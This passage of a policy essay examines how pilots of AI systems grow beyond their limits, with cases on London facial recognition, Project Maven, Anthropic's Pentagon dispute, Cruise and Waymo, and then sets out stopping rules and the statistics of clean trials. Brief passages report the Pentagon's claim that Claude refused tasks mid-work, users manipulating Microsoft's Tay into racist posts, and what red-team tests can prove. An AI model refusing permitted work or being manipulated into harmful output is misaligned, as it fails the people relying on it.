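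The programmes for vetted users look harder to reverse. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and OpenAI says Daybreak now includes thousands of security professionals. Customers come to depend on the tools, and each new version finds more flaws than the last. A developer can end a customer's access in a minute, but the customer keeps the details of every flaw the model found and all the attack code it wrote. Only patching the flaws makes this material harmless, and so far patching has been much slower than the growth in access.

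## Public-sector, military and robotaxi pilots that grew

Anthropic and OpenAI set most of the limits on their restricted models themselves. When a police force, an army or a taxi company uses AI, others also have a say in the limits, including courts, regulators and suppliers. The people affected often have no say, such as pedestrians who pass a police camera in central London without having agreed to be part of a trial.

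### Ten trials of facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the software finds a match, officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. By February 2019 the Met had held ten trials, including one at the docks in Hull to help another force. These were real police operations, in which officers stopped and arrested people.

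Fussey and Murray, two researchers from the University of Essex, observed the last six trials from start to finish. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) follows 42 matches from the first alert to the result.

| What happened to the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers did not believe it and took no action | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
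| Officers stopped the person, who was the wrong one | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the right one | 8 |
| **Total** | **42** |

The often-quoted figure of 8 correct matches out of 42 (19 per cent) may be too harsh on the software, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people. The 22 completed stops are a better guide to what the public experienced. An officer had judged the match credible in each case, yet 14 of the 22 people stopped (64 per cent) had been misidentified. The force told its officers to use their own judgement, but Fussey and Murray saw a "presumption to intervene" once the software had raised an alert.

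The trials also affected people they were not meant to target. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so the software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that probably would not have put them on the list. Officers treated some people as suspicious for avoiding the cameras, although the Met said the trials depended on public consent.

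### Could any result have ended the trials?

The Met planned to evaluate how well the technology would perform in operations, what affected its performance, and which useful features it lacked. None of these questions set a result that would require the police to stop, so even very poor accuracy would only have answered the first. Fussey and Murray found no clear measure of success for facial recognition as a policing tactic, as opposed to software.

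Paul Wiles, then the government's Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs in March 2019 that the police tend to treat a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". He thought a trial should end in a decision, based on the evidence, about whether to go ahead at all.

The Met had a reasonable argument for testing on real streets. When it later ran a trial using only volunteers, the evaluators thought the artificial setting taught them little about police work. Wiles accepted that well-designed public trials could be justified and said the Met's methods had improved. The force also gave Fussey and Murray remarkably open access. These steps improved the evidence, but nobody had agreed beforehand what to do if the results were bad.

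In May 2019, after the tenth trial, the London Policing Ethics Panel, an outside body that advises City Hall, said the police should use facial recognition only if they could meet five conditions (London City Hall's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019)). The first concerned the benefit to public safety, and according to The Independent's *'Death knell' for facial recognition*, the panel said a "marginal benefit" would not be enough. The same article quoted a spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, as saying the force must meet the conditions before using the technology. But the panel did not specify how large the benefit had to be, and it could only advise.

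If the Met had written in 2016 that it would end the pilot once more than half of its stops were of the wrong person, the six trials that Fussey and Murray observed would have failed that test by a wide margin. The police could fairly have argued that 22 stops is a small sample, and that a brief identity check is justified if it catches a violent criminal. Those are good arguments for a different threshold or more testing, but without a written limit the police never had to make them.

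### From trials to routine use

In July 2019 Fussey and Murray called for live trials to stop until the police had dealt with their concerns (Rowe, in *Police live facial recognition queried*). In October the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, asked the government for a binding code of practice. The government had not produced one by 16 January 2020, when the Met's commissioner, Cressida Dick, told the mayor that she intended to use the technology. According to a note of the meeting published by the Mayor of London (2020), she also described the force's work on the panel's conditions. The note lists no decision for the mayor to make.

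The Met announced routine use eight days later. Assistant commissioner Nick Ephgrave called the technology "tried-and-tested" and said "we have a duty to use new technologies to keep people safe", according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to launch facial recognition operationally*. A duty to use new technology would justify adopting it after almost any trial result. Operations began in Stratford on 11 February, and that day Siân Berry, a member of the London Assembly, complained that the Met had not satisfied the panel's conditions (London Assembly's *Met facial going live today ‘yet another infringement of basic rights’* (2020)).

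Much stronger evidence on accuracy came three years later, in April 2023, when the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the Met's software under operational conditions. At the recommended setting, the software correctly recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have found and wrongly flagged 0.017 per cent of passers-by, or about one in 6,000 (Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*). The laboratory also found settings at which performance did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The police could have commissioned a study like this before going operational.

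By 2026 the Met was using facial recognition on a far larger scale. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports the force's own figures of more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and more than 3 million faces scanned in the previous year. The Met counted 12 false alerts among those 3 million scans, and none led to an arrest. The laboratory's rate would have produced about 500. A stricter setting could explain much of the difference, because it produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

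The force then ran another pilot, with cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people scanned. In June 2026 the Met said it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The arrests show that the cameras find wanted people, but judging the benefit would also require knowing how many of them the same officers would have caught in other ways.

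Sir Mark Rowley, who now runs the Met, said policing "will fail" unless it can use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). This argument from rivalry has some force, but it supports every police technology equally, so it does not help anyone decide where to put a camera.

The legal position is more settled than it was, though Parliament has still passed no law specifically about live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, but accepted that a force's own policy could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis (Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). In April 2026 the High Court found the Met's policy sufficient and rejected a challenge from the campaigner Silkie Carlo and from Shaun Thompson,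 a youth worker whom police had detained for half an hour because the software confused him with his brother. Thompson said he would appeal.

The Met's policy restricts the cameras to three situations, one of which is a "crime hotspot". At the hearing, lawyers for Thompson and Carlo said the Met used the hotspot category for the vast majority of deployments and had applied it to vast areas of London. They also said that watchlists regularly held 16,000 to 17,000 images, and that "serious crime" covered any offence carrying a year or more in prison (Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears*). The Met's lawyers replied that the policy left no room for arbitrary choices, and the court agreed that people could foresee well enough when it would apply.

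Someone deciding from scratch in January 2020 would probably have waited for better tests. Someone deciding from scratch in 2026 would have much less reason to worry about accuracy and could reasonably choose to use the technology, though they might still want a shorter watchlist.

### Project Maven: from drone video to targeting

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, told the team to build software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. He called this the "first task", which made it clear that others would follow, but he set no criteria for deciding on them.

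Google supplied some of the early software for the Pentagon's Maven project. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest. Google replied that the work was for "non-offensive uses only", but soon announced that it would not renew its contract, which expired in 2019. Other companies continued the work, most prominently the data-analysis firm Palantir. Google's assurance applied only to its own contract and did not limit what the Pentagon did with Maven afterwards.

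| Date | What Maven did, and for whom | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | labelled objects in drone video for analysts | Google executives valued their contract at $9 million |
| February 2024 | helped to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria | |
| May 2024 | the Maven Smart System brought together maps, sensor data and proposed targets for five military commands | $480 million for Palantir over five years |
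| May 2025 | had more than 20,000 users | a further $795 million, for a maximum of about $1.3 billion |
| March 2026 | became a system for the whole military | a long-term place in the defence budget |

NATO also bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. The last row of the table comes from a memorandum that Reuters reported in March 2026. In it, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told military leaders that the system would become a "program of record" by the end of September. The Pentagon uses this term for an established programme with its own planned funding, which is much harder to cancel than an experiment.

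The military had evidence that Maven was useful. Emelia Probasco found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an army corps using it could run its targeting work with about 20 people, compared with roughly 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. This comparison measures the staff's efficiency, and is much weaker evidence of whether they chose the right targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps' human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

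Officials said that people still made the final decision on every strike. If so, the formal limit on Maven's autonomy had held since 2017. But if 20 people handle the work of 2,000, each has far less time to check a proposed target, so the same rule gives less protection. A doctor who signs a day's notes in one batch weakens review in the same way, though the stakes are lower.

Maven's growth was deliberate and at least partly planned. Someone new to the program would probably also have extended it beyond drone video, because it reduced the staff needed. Whether they would have used it to find targets so soon depends on how accurate it was in tests under real conditions, and the military has not published most of those tests.

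### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Starting in 2024, Palantir was also one of the companies that brought Claude into classified military systems. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two exclusions, which a federal appeals court described as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

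In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which let the department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

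The disagreement was mainly about who should decide. The department said it did not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or to use autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a supplier making the final decision. The law already limits the armed forces, and a government, unlike a software company, can claim to have been elected.

The department also argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused a task in the middle of an operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic also ruled out "battlefield management applications"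 and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). If Michael is right, Anthropic's terms ban much more than the two exclusions in the court's account, and would affect a lot of ordinary military work.

Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy. On this view, a contract limited to "lawful" uses gives little protection where the law is out of date. In court, Anthropic said the department was punishing it for its public statements. It also said the ruling against it gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who had shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

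Each side's case has a weakness. A department that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it without restricting what its other contractors use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had resolved the refusals that the court cited, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Anthropic wanted to keep a limit whose boundaries someone would have to interpret during operations, and a commander can't easily plan around that.

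The department had issued two designations, each under a different law. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, because the law behind it can apply to a supplier without bad intentions. The majority also thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public statements, had prompted the order (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

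The surviving designation was still in force in late November 2026. On 18 November, the government had opposed a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably grant one. Michael said the same day that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had relied on Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

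Neither side based its public case on tests of how Claude performs in the excluded uses. The pressure came from a short deadline that soon became public, after which either side would have hurt its reputation by giving way. Judge Lin found that the department had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. OpenAI added commercial pressure by announcing its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Anthropic kept its limit on uses and lost the department as a customer.

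### Cruise: a permit to expand, and its suspension

On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless taxi rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, could previously charge only at night and in part of the city. The commission set no limit on the number of cars.

City officials had opposed the expansion. The fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way. But California regulates these cars at the state level. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they are safe enough for the road, and the commission decides whether they may carry passengers. John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted in favour, said there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in the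 technology's potential to make roads safer.

Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software misjudged the type of collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The car's initial impact with her was largely bad luck, but the software was at fault for moving again, and a cautious human driver would almost certainly have stayed put.

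Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video but had connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

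Cruise resumed testing with human drivers in 2024, but General Motors ended the robotaxi programme that December, even though it had already spent more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money that robotaxis would still need, and the growing competition.

### Waymo: growth with published safety data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received the same permission on the same day as Cruise. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 and then expanded to Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. In a new city, Waymo usually starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries employees without one, and finally admits the public.

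Waymo also publishes data on its crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re looked at insurance claims over 25.3 million miles:

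| Type of claim | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 78 | 9 |
| Injury to people | 26 | 2 |

Waymo employees took part in both studies, so independent replication would be valuable. Estimates of human crashes are also uncertain, because people don't report every minor one. But the differences are large enough that moderate errors would not remove them, and insurers have good reason to count claims accurately. The evidence on deaths is weaker. American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so the 127 million miles Waymo had covered by early 2026 are too few for a reliable comparison.

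A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

Someone deciding afresh in 2026 would probably let Waymo keep expanding, and of these examples, Waymo's is the strongest case for expansion. There was much less evidence in August 2023, when the commission gave both companies the same freedom before it could tell which one deserved it. It found out from what then happened on the streets.

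### Which limits moved, and who could move them

| Case | Limits that moved | Who had the authority |
|---|---|---|
| London facial recognition | duration, as trials became routine; people affected, from crowds at ten trials to millions a year | the Met, within limits that courts have set |
| Project Maven | users, uses, people affected and duration | the Pentagon, with money from Congress |
| Claude at the Pentagon | first uses, as Anthropic loosened its terms; then users, as the department excluded it | Anthropic over its terms; the department over whom it buys from |
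| Cruise | users, as paid rides spread to all hours and areas; people affected on the roads | two state agencies; General Motors ended the programme |
| Waymo | users and people affected, in one city after another | state agencies, and the company within its permits |

Safeguards did not always weaken as the other limits loosened. The Met's software became more accurate, and Maven still required human approval, though each person had more to approve. Cruise and Waymo had already made their largest change in autonomy, removing the safety driver, before the August vote.

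The Met and the Pentagon each ran its own trial of a technology it wanted, then decided whether to keep it. Nobody inside either organisation had a strong reason to record a result that would end the work. Cruise, by contrast, had to satisfy a regulator that gained nothing from the company's success, and the DMV took away its permits 22 days after the crash. San Francisco's fire department had no vote, although it had the most direct experience of the problem.

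## Writing the limits before launch

People agree on a reason to stop most easily before a pilot begins, when nobody has yet spent much on it, come to depend on it or promised it in public. The agreement can fit on one page, but writing it takes seven steps:

1. State the question the pilot has to answer.
2. Fill in the six bounds.
3. Write the conditions for widening, holding and stopping.
4. Name who decides.
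5. Set an expiry date.
6. Fund the exit.
7. Draft the public announcement.

The announcement comes last because it should promise only what the earlier steps have settled.

### The question

*Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of British government pilots, distinguishes impact pilots, which test whether a policy works, from process pilots, which test how best to deliver it. An impact pilot of a hospital's note-writing tool would compare notes and working hours in a clinic that uses the tool with those in a similar clinic that doesn't. A process pilot would look at training, microphones and how long doctors take to get used to the tool. The process pilot is cheaper and quicker, and it is enough if good studies from similar hospitals already show that the tool works. But the hospital can't then cite its own pilot as proof of that.

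Jowell advised against running a pilot if the policy is already "cast in stone". According to PIRU, a British health-policy research unit, his review found that many so-called pilots either had no evaluation or had evaluators who reported only after the decision.

A team can check for this by writing down the worst plausible result and how they would respond. If they would still go ahead with the same rollout and add training, the pilot isn't testing whether to roll out the system. The Metropolitan Police's trials of facial recognition had this problem.

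Monitoring a settled policy can still catch faults, but Jowell wanted officials to call it something other than a pilot. American federal agencies, however, have a reason to keep calling an AI project a pilot for as long as they can. Rules from 2025 let them save work by skipping some of the usual risk checks for AI pilots of limited scale and duration.

### The six bounds

Each bound can be tight or loose, and the looser choice often has something to be said for it.

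| Bound | Tighter choice | Looser choice, and its advantage | Sign of a badly written bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | named people | anyone in a certain job, which copes better with staff changes | nobody has a current list |
| Uses | a list of permitted tasks | a list of banned tasks, so that users can discover new uses | the list ends with "and similar tasks" |
| Safeguards | named safeguards that stay on throughout | a required result, so that the team can improve its methods | nobody knows which safeguards were on last Tuesday |
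| Autonomy | a person approves every action | a person approves only risky actions, and has more time for each | people approve actions within a second or two |
| People affected | only people who have agreed | everyone the service normally deals with, who are more representative | the charter mentions only users |
| Duration | a fixed date | a fixed number of sessions, which guarantees enough evidence | "until further notice" |

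A model's supplier can help enforce these limits. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) suggests that suppliers require customers to keep to a predefined scope, so that nobody uses a model in conditions it was never tested for. Blocking other uses in software is more reliable than forbidding them by contract.

The safeguards entry should also name the model version. If a supplier replaces the model after 18,000 sessions of a 20,000-session pilot, the hospital will have only 2,000 sessions of evidence about the version it will go on using. Freezing the version gives cleaner evidence, but leaving a dangerous fault in place to protect that evidence would be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the version except for safety fixes, record each fix, and restart the session count if a fix could change the results.

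### Conditions for widening, holding and stopping

A condition for expanding a pilot must be measurable, so that someone who wants the pilot to grow and someone who wants it to end would agree on whether the pilot had met it. Anthropic's April condition for a wider release required having "made progress" on safeguards, which those two people could keep disputing. The condition must also name the next scope, because evidence gathered under one set of limits supports only a release with similar limits.

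| Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|
| "We will extend the tool once the pilot has shown that it is safe." | "We will extend the tool to the other four clinics, for visit notes only and with a doctor reading every draft, if two doctors from outside the pilot find serious errors in no more than 4 of 1,000 signed notes drawn at random." |

The hospital could use the weak version to justify anything from a second clinic to letting the tool file notes by itself.

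The limit of 4 comes from a rate the hospital is willing to accept. Suppose an earlier audit found serious errors in 1 per cent of the notes that doctors typed themselves. If the tool had the same rate, a sample of 1,000 notes would contain 10 serious errors on average. The reviewers would find 4 or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time, and 16 or more about 5 per cent of the time. So 4 or fewer is good evidence that the tool does better than typing, and 16 or more that it does worse. A count from 5 to 15 would not clearly show whether the tool is better or worse.

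People often forget to write an instruction for that middle range. Holding means keeping the same scope for a stated period while gathering more evidence. Without a rule for when to hold, whoever argues hardest decides what to do about an unclear result.

Checking results repeatedly makes it more likely that a team will stop testing because of a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for this. The team sets a threshold for the chance of seeing a new kind of failure, tests the system on randomly drawn inputs, and keeps recalculating an upper limit on that chance. It stops testing when the limit falls below the threshold. The method keeps the overall risk of stopping too early low, however often the team checks.

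Stopping rules have to work before the full sample is in. Medical researchers often set them out in a table. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of vein-widening in people with multiple sclerosis, set the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events at 4 per cent. The investigators had to consider whether to continue if such events affected two of the first 27 patients, three of the first 44 or four of the first 61. This let them allow for events unrelated to the treatment, but they could also use that discretion to explain away real harm. For severe harm, an automatic pause is safer, because the system stays off while the team debates the cause.

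Jowell doubted that governments would publish precise conditions, because he thought they would add so many caveats to their definitions of success and failure that the definitions became meaningless. He suggested that they publish the timetable for releasing results instead, so that nobody could suspect them of burying bad news. That is sensible advice for a school reform with a dozen aims. A condition for a single expansion of one AI tool is much easier to state precisely, and a hospital can publish both the condition and the timetable.

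In the strong version, doctors from outside the pilot do the counting, so that its manager can't record serious errors as minor ones.

### What a clean pilot can rule out

The most serious incidents are often too rare to appear in a pilot. Suppose a developer gives 200 approved customers access to a model, and they use it for 20,000 sessions without a serious incident. The developer then plans a public release, with 5 million sessions a month.

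Assume that every session has the same small chance, *p*, of a serious incident, and that sessions don't influence one another. The chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, find the upper limit by asking how high *p* could be if a clean run still had a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

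Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

For 20,000 sessions without a serious incident, the upper limit is 3/20,000, or 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions. At 5 million sessions a month, that rate would produce about 750 serious incidents. The true number may be zero, but the developer can't cite the pilot as evidence that it will be below 750.

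| Clean sessions in the pilot | Upper limit on the rate | Incidents this allows in 5 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 750 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 75 |
| 1.5 million | 2 in 1 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 |

To rule out more than one incident a month, the developer would need about 15 million sessions without an incident, which would take more than 60 years at 20,000 sessions a month. The public release would reach that number in three months, but the public would be exposed to the risk during that time. A single incident in the pilot would raise the upper limit on the incident rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 1,200 incidents a month after release.

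Small samples are much better at ruling out common harms. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients also received a protective treatment and none lost hearing, doctors could be 90 per cent confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment was below 31 per cent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the same is true of AI safety tests. About 300 prompts without a harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent, but lower rates are harder to detect. One well-known test has only 520 prompts. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass it 59 per cent of the time, and a model that does harm half as often would pass it 77 per cent of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes them.

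A developer that can't collect 15 million sessions in advance can expand the release in stages. Suppose it will accept at most 30 incidents in each stage. After 20,000 clean sessions, the rule of three supports a stage of 200,000. If that stage is also clean, the total of 220,000 supports a further stage of about 2.2 million. A limit of 30 might be acceptable for lost files, but it would be far too high for deaths.

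Deliberate attacks can also provide evidence faster than ordinary use. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way.

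### Why results from vetted users don't carry over

The rule of three applies only if the pilot's sessions resemble later ones. Developers choose approved customers partly because those customers are unlikely to misuse the model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sessions after the public release is an attempt at misuse, or 5,000 attempts a month. If the pilot included no attempts, its 20,000 clean sessions can't be used to estimate how many of those attempts would succeed, and more sessions from the same customers wouldn't help.

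Microsoft discovered this with Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter in March 2016 after trying it out with various groups of users. Within a day, people got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it down. Solaiman and colleagues use Tay as an example of the harm that people with little technical skill can do. Attackers also share what they learn, so one person's discovery can raise the incident rate overnight, whereas the rule of three assumes a constant rate.

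Harmless users will differ too, because the public will ask about far more subjects than the 200 customers did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can behave safely in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then use the riskiest queries to forecast how the model will behave over many more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a test of 20,000 queries could support forecasts for 20 million, but only if the public's queries resembled the tested ones.

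Smaller groups within the pilot need their own calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups such as age groups. If only 300 of the 20,000 sessions were in Welsh, the upper limit for those sessions is 1 per cent.

Sessions by the same customer are also likely to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of sessions by different people. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem, because each child had the varnish several times. No child had a related adverse event, so the researchers couldn't estimate the correlation between one child's results, and they calculated the limit for three degrees of correlation. The table does the same for 200 customers with 100 sessions each, using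 the standard correction, which divides the number of sessions by 1 + 99 × the correlation.

| Correlation between one customer's sessions | Equivalent number of independent sessions | Incidents allowed in 5 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 20,000 | 750 |
| 0.5 | about 400 | about 38,000 |
| 1 (identical) | 200 | 75,000 |

The true correlation is probably much nearer 0 than 1, but a pilot without incidents can't show where it lies.

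Finally, a pilot may report no incidents because nobody searched thoroughly for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, and how many patients they followed for how long. If the developer's staff read only one session in ten and had no other way to learn of incidents, only 2,000 of the pilot's 20,000 sessions are known to be clean, and the limit rises to 7,500 incidents a month.

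### Who decides

The pilot's manager knows the most and can decide the fastest, but would have to announce their own failure. A senior executive is less involved, though they may have approved the budget. Committees bring more views, but members with doubts may keep quiet, as the admirals did at the War Council in 1915. An outside regulator has the least to gain from the project, although it may know little about the details.

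Several people should each be able to pause the pilot on their own, because a mistaken pause usually delays the work by only a few days, but expanding the pilot's scope should require a recorded vote by a single named body.

Jowell recommended that the ministers and officials closest to a policy keep their distance from decisions about a pilot's methods and how to publish its results. But he found that evaluations were at risk when a minister lost interest, so a pilot needs a supporter as well as someone else to judge its results. The supporter can protect the pilot's budget without having a vote on the outcome.

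If the charter gives the decision to "leadership" or "the project team", it has not named anyone. One way to check is to ask two team members separately who could refuse to widen the pilot. They should give the same name.

### Expiry dates, and how legislatures have used them

Permission with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, so the people who want to continue have to make their case. Legislatures have long used such provisions, which they call sunset clauses.

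| Temporary law | First time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British income tax, 1842 | three years | Parliament has renewed it ever since |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | six months | Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
| US independent counsel law, 1978 | five years | Congress renewed it three times, with one gap, and let it lapse in 1999 |
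| US ban on certain assault weapons, 1994 | ten years | Congress let it lapse in 2004 |
| 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | about four years | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 after repeated renewals |
| Australian power to detain people for questioning about terrorism, 2003 | three years | Parliament kept extending it, and repealed it in 2020 |

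The Australian security agency never used its detention power, yet Parliament went on renewing it for years.

These laws are well known, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work in general. American states have applied the idea more systematically, by setting dates on which government agencies would close unless legislators voted to keep them. Colorado began this in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. In a survey published in 1990, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law and, in several hundred reviews since 1977, has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more into other bodies. Renewal is therefore by far the most common result, even where a permanent commission does the reviews.

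Expiry dates can still be useful even when a power is renewed. One of the surveillance powers was due to lapse in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the power but banned the bulk collection. Many members had long wanted the ban, and the deadline forced a vote on it.

The laws that lapsed had powerful opponents. Gun owners campaigned against the weapons ban, and by 1999 independent counsels had investigated presidents of both parties. The surveillance powers had organised support from the agencies that used them, and legislators feared that voters would blame them for any attack after a lapse. An AI pilot that has gone well for six months is in a similar position to the surveillance powers, since its users will ask for a renewal and the people it might harm may not know it exists.

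An expiry date is therefore more likely to work if the charter limits the number of renewals and requires a report on the results several weeks before that date. The system should also switch itself off when the date arrives, because it will probably stay on if someone has to remember to do it.

The period shouldn't be too short either. Jowell heard of pilots that had ended before the policy had time to take effect, so the policy wrongly appeared to have failed. Doctors may be slower with a new tool for the first month simply because it is new.

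### Paying for the exit

If an organisation cancels its old system on the day the pilot starts, stopping the pilot will leave it with no system. Keeping the old system running is safest but means paying for two. Reserving money to restore the old system is cheaper, and works if the staff still know how to use it and the supplier still sells it.

The contract can also make it easier to stop using an AI system. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes US rules that require federal agencies to stop or pause any high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. Companion guidance on buying AI recommends contract terms that let an agency move its data to another supplier.

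Gipiškis and colleagues also recommend setting aside staff and time for risk management before a release, because a single round of attack testing can take several experts hundreds of hours. In one British department that Jowell surveyed, pilots and trials received 0.5 to 2 per cent of a programme's budget, and many analysts thought departments should spend more.

If nobody can say what stopping would cost, nobody has planned for it.

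### An announcement that allows for stopping

If the organisation says very little in public, it keeps its options open but can also easily abandon the conditions unnoticed. Publishing the conditions makes that harder and lets outsiders check the result. Publishing is better for most pilots that affect the public, provided the announcement treats stopping as a normal outcome. Jowell thought a pilot that exposes a flawed policy should count as a success, because it may prevent a larger and more expensive failure.

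Jowell advised against calling pilots "trailblazers" or "pathfinders", because such names create expectations that make a neutral evaluation harder. An announcement that gives a date for the full rollout creates the same problem.

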